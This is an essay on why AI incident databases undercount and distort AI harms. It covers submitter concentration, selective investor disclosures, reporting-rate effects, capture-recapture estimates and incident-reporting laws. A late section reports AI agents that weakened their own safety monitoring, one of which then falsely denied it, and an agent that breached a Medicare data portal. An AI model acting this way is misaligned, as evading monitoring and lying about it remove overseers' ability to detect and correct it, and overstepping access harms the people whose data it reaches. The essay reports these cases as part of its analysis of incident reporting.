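A few people submit much of the AI Incident Database. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that in May 2024 the top seven submitters accounted for over 70% of its 657 incidents, and four named people for about half. One person had submitted 149. The second-largest submitter is listed as "Anonymous", which may be many people. The pool of contributors was still fairly narrow in 2026, when Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors with an average of 40 submissions each.

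This concentration isn't necessarily a fault. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025), the top submitters are current or former editors, who know the database's definition and may search more evenly than casual readers would. But their interests and free time also shape the record. Richards and colleagues found seven incidents involving ShotSpotter, a system that police use to locate gunfire by sound, and suggest that a small team of editors may have caused this focus. One prolific submitter reported looking for more articles about an incident only until new ones added nothing or time ran out.

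Coverage also varies by language and country. Richards and colleagues report that the database's media reports are almost exclusively in English. In AIAAIC, Agarwal and Nene found 424 incidents for the United States and 21 for India. Some of this gap may reflect a real difference in incidents, since American companies adopted many AI systems early, but we can't tell how much from the counts.

Companies add very little to incident databases. In 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors began tagging public responses from the organizations responsible for an incident. Richards and colleagues checked the 163 reports with this tag and found that only 5 were official responses from a developer or deployer. None appeared to have come to the database directly from the company.

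### What companies tell their investors

Company filings are a source that doesn't depend on journalists. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether these disclosures cover the harms in the incident databases.

The researchers collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies and used language models to sort both the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types. A human coder who labeled 100 of the incidents agreed closely with the main model. For the 1,901 incidents where the company had filed both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the filings mentioned that type of risk.

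| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies' filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as crashes of self-driving cars, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases, or 1.7%. Disclosures that companies are legally required to make to investors are therefore also highly selective, and mostly cover harms that could cost the company money.

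The study can find incidents missing from the filings only if at least one of the three databases recorded them, so it can't show what the databases themselves miss. Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that media coverage favors large companies from English-speaking countries. They also had to exclude private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Misuse by malicious people makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because records of such misuse often name no company.

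Matching by type of risk is lenient because a general warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed" can count as disclosure. Even under a looser rule that counts a warning about any AI harm, 26% of the incidents had no matching warning in the filings.

The share of incidents that filings missed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Of the 972 times a company began to disclose a type of risk, only 6% followed a similar incident of its own in the previous year, so companies were probably not responding to their own failures. Disclosures of many kinds rose together after ChatGPT's release.

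### Why a rising count may not mean rising harm

The AI Incident Database grew from 657 incidents in May 2024 to 1,460 about two years later, so it added more in those two years than in its entire earlier history. Mengesha and colleagues point out that raw counts mix three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × chance that a harm is recorded

In the table, recorded incidents double from 50 to 100 for four different reasons.

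| What changed | Uses | Harms per million uses | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | 10 | 5% | 50 |
| Systems became more dangerous | 100 million | 20 | 5% | 100 |
| People used them more | 200 million | 10 | 5% | 100 |
| Reporting improved | 100 million | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Systems became safer, but use and reporting grew | 400 million | 2.5 | 10% | 100 |

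Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these factors for conversations in which US users sought support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They combined OpenAI's published figures with estimates of how many people used chatbots. They estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of harmful conversations therefore grew by a factor of 1.7, while their share of the total fell from 60% to 33%.

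Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 to 12 over the same period, much faster than the estimated harm. In the OECD monitor, they rose from 8 to 77, but the researchers found only three distinct individual cases among the 77 after removing duplicates and general articles.

The estimates of harm are rough. OpenAI's figures for bad responses came from "challenging" conversations, so applying them to every conversation about self-harm probably exaggerates the total. The researchers put only a 59% probability on their conclusion that use was growing while harm per use was falling. Even so, the incident counts alone would have given no reason to suspect that chatbots were becoming safer per conversation.

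A count of incidents can still show the trend in total harm if the share recorded stays constant. But when that share is small, a change of a few percentage points can greatly alter the count. In drug safety, researchers can measure the share by searching intensively for side effects and comparing the results with what doctors and others chose to report. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. If AI incidents were similar, an increase in reporting from 6% to 12% would double the count without any change in harm. There is no comparable estimate for AI, and the share recorded probably differs greatly between fatal car crashes and biased credit scores.

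Databases can also list incidents under dates long after the harm began. Among incidents for which Allmendinger and colleagues knew both dates, the median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter it was at least 485 days. A chart by listed date can therefore show harm from one year as an increase in the next. Our World in Data also warns, in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, that the AI Incident Database's figures for past years continue to change, so the most recent years may appear to have had fewer incidents than they did.

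### Estimating the unseen cases from two lists

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases are missing from the overlap between two lists. Suppose one list has 300 incidents, another has 200, and 60 appear on both. If the lists are independent, the second is a fair test of the first. The first list contains 60 of the second list's 200 incidents, or 30%, so it presumably contains 30% of all incidents:

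estimated total = (300 × 200) / 60 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 300 + 200 − 60 = 440 different incidents, which leaves 560 of the estimated 1,000 on neither list. Chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% margin of error of about 190 either way.

If both lists draw on the same news, the estimate will be too low. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, of which 200 are sensational. The first list includes 80% of the sensational ones and 17.5% of the rest, and the second includes 60% and 10%. They still have 300 and 200 incidents, but now share about 110. The formula gives a total of 545, just over half the true number. If some incidents have no chance of reaching the news, the estimate leaves them out completely, however many there are.

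Missed matches, by contrast, raise the estimate. If an analyst failed to match 20 of the 60 shared incidents because their headlines differed, the estimated total would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. This is a risk with the OECD monitor, where later coverage of an incident can appear as a new event.

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of AI incidents. The nearest work, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), applies the method to AI agents' actions that are missing from computer logs, but uses only synthetic data. A dataset's sources can rule the method out. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, was going to be compared with two other lists to estimate how many accidents were missing, but its developers dropped the plan because they had already built the corpus partly from those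 lists.

The AI databases have the same problem on a smaller scale. Agarwal and Nene list AIAAIC as the submitter of 25 incidents in the AI Incident Database, so some of the overlap between the two comes from copying. A better second list would come from a source that doesn't follow the news, such as insurance claims. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) want insurers to build a shared incident database that combines public reports with their customers' private data. Even then, confidential settlements might keep insured incidents out of the press, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimated total too high.

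### Bounds on what the record shows

Incident databases favor highly visible events, so they may distort the relationship between how much human oversight a system has and how often its failures lead to harm. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) suggest using Manski's worst-case bounds to calculate how far the true relationship could differ from the recorded one for a given share of unreported incidents. They propose this for future research and haven't applied it to data.

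Suppose 60% of recorded incidents involve highly automated systems. If 10% of all incidents are unreported, the true share is between 54% and 64%. If half are unreported, it is between 30% and 80%. If 94% are unreported, as is typical in the drug studies, it is between 4% and 98%. We can be sure that most incidents involve highly automated systems only if fewer than 17% of all incidents are unreported.

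The database gives only a lower bound on the total number of incidents, so the analyst has to supply the unreported share. The bounds are still useful because they show how complete reporting would have to be before a pattern in the database could support a conclusion.

### Incidents that came to light late

Several incidents from 2026 were missing for months before they appeared. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

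In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had the tip all along, but a tip in a spam folder gives no sign that an AI system sent it, so they depended on Anthropic to identify the source.

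By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The small number of later cases could reflect a delay in publication rather than better behavior. If ten incidents happened every month and a company published each one four months later, its list in mid-October would include everything up to mid-June and nothing afterwards, even though the rate had never changed. To tell improvement from delay, readers need to know when the company discovered each incident as well as when it happened.

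Some incidents also reduce their own chance of being detected. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. If other agents weakened monitoring enough to escape detection, incident databases would not include their cases.

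### Which filters a legal duty removes

The EU AI Act has the broadest reporting duty. Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to national authorities, and providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks must report them to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. Nobody has to combine the reports or make them public.

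The American state laws apply to far fewer companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report critical incidents within 15 days. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to report such incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 (for all three laws, see The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). According to Mengesha and colleagues, the California and New York laws cover only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control, and neither requires public disclosure.

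A duty to report acts mainly on the disclosure filter. It also removes the capture filter if the authority publishes the reports it receives. If the authority kept them confidential, the public record would not improve. If both filters disappeared in the earlier example, the database would contain 583 of the chatbot cases and 194 of the credit cases, and the gap would shrink from tenfold to threefold. The remaining gap comes from detection, attribution and recording, which a duty to report doesn't affect.

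The scope filter may become stricter. One threatening message is not a catastrophe, so the California and New York laws would cover neither harm in the example. The Medicare incident was a security breach, but Australia's prime minister described its direct effects as minor. Whether such an event counts would depend on how regulators read the definition.

A deadline also can't start before the company knows about the incident, which gives companies an incentive to look less hard so that they have less to report. Two other legal duties address detection more directly. The EU Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on their systems' performance in use, though Mengesha and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify a method of analysis. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois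 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Voluntary reports can cover what the legal definitions leave out. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reporting to an independent body. Trout and colleagues also propose mandatory disclosure of severe incidents, plus an anonymized voluntary database modeled on NASA's reporting system for aviation. People may be more willing to describe a near miss if they don't expect punishment or bad publicity. But voluntary reports would still come only from those who chose to submit them, so counting them would be no better a way to measure harm.

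### Learning from incidents and counting them

The people who build these databases can fairly reply that they never meant to measure how common AI harms are. Paeth and colleagues, who include the AI Incident Database's editors, describe its goal as making similar incidents less likely to happen again. One well-documented crash can reveal a design fault even if many other crashes are missing from the database, just as one successful red-team attack proves that a weakness exists.

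Richards and colleagues argue that the database's greatest value is in showing how companies, victims and lawmakers respond to harm. They studied, for example, how fake nude images of students at a New Jersey high school led parents to organize and lawmakers to propose legislation. They compare cases within the database and avoid claims about AI incidents in general, which is a sound way to use a selective record.

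*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists four uses of incident data: preventing past harms from recurring, finding new risks, evaluating safety measures and estimating risks for insurance. A single case can serve the first two, but an insurer setting a price needs a rate, and so does a regulator who wants to know whether a safety measure reduced harm.

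Selection can also hinder learning, because nobody can learn from a kind of harm that is never recorded. News reports often lack the technical detail that a developer would need to prevent a repeat. Aviation databases, which inspired the AI Incident Database, draw on the work of specialist investigators and, in the United States, on reports required by law.

For harms that are very common, or too private for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. For example, OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A database built from news reports could not have produced this estimate, because these conversations almost never become news.
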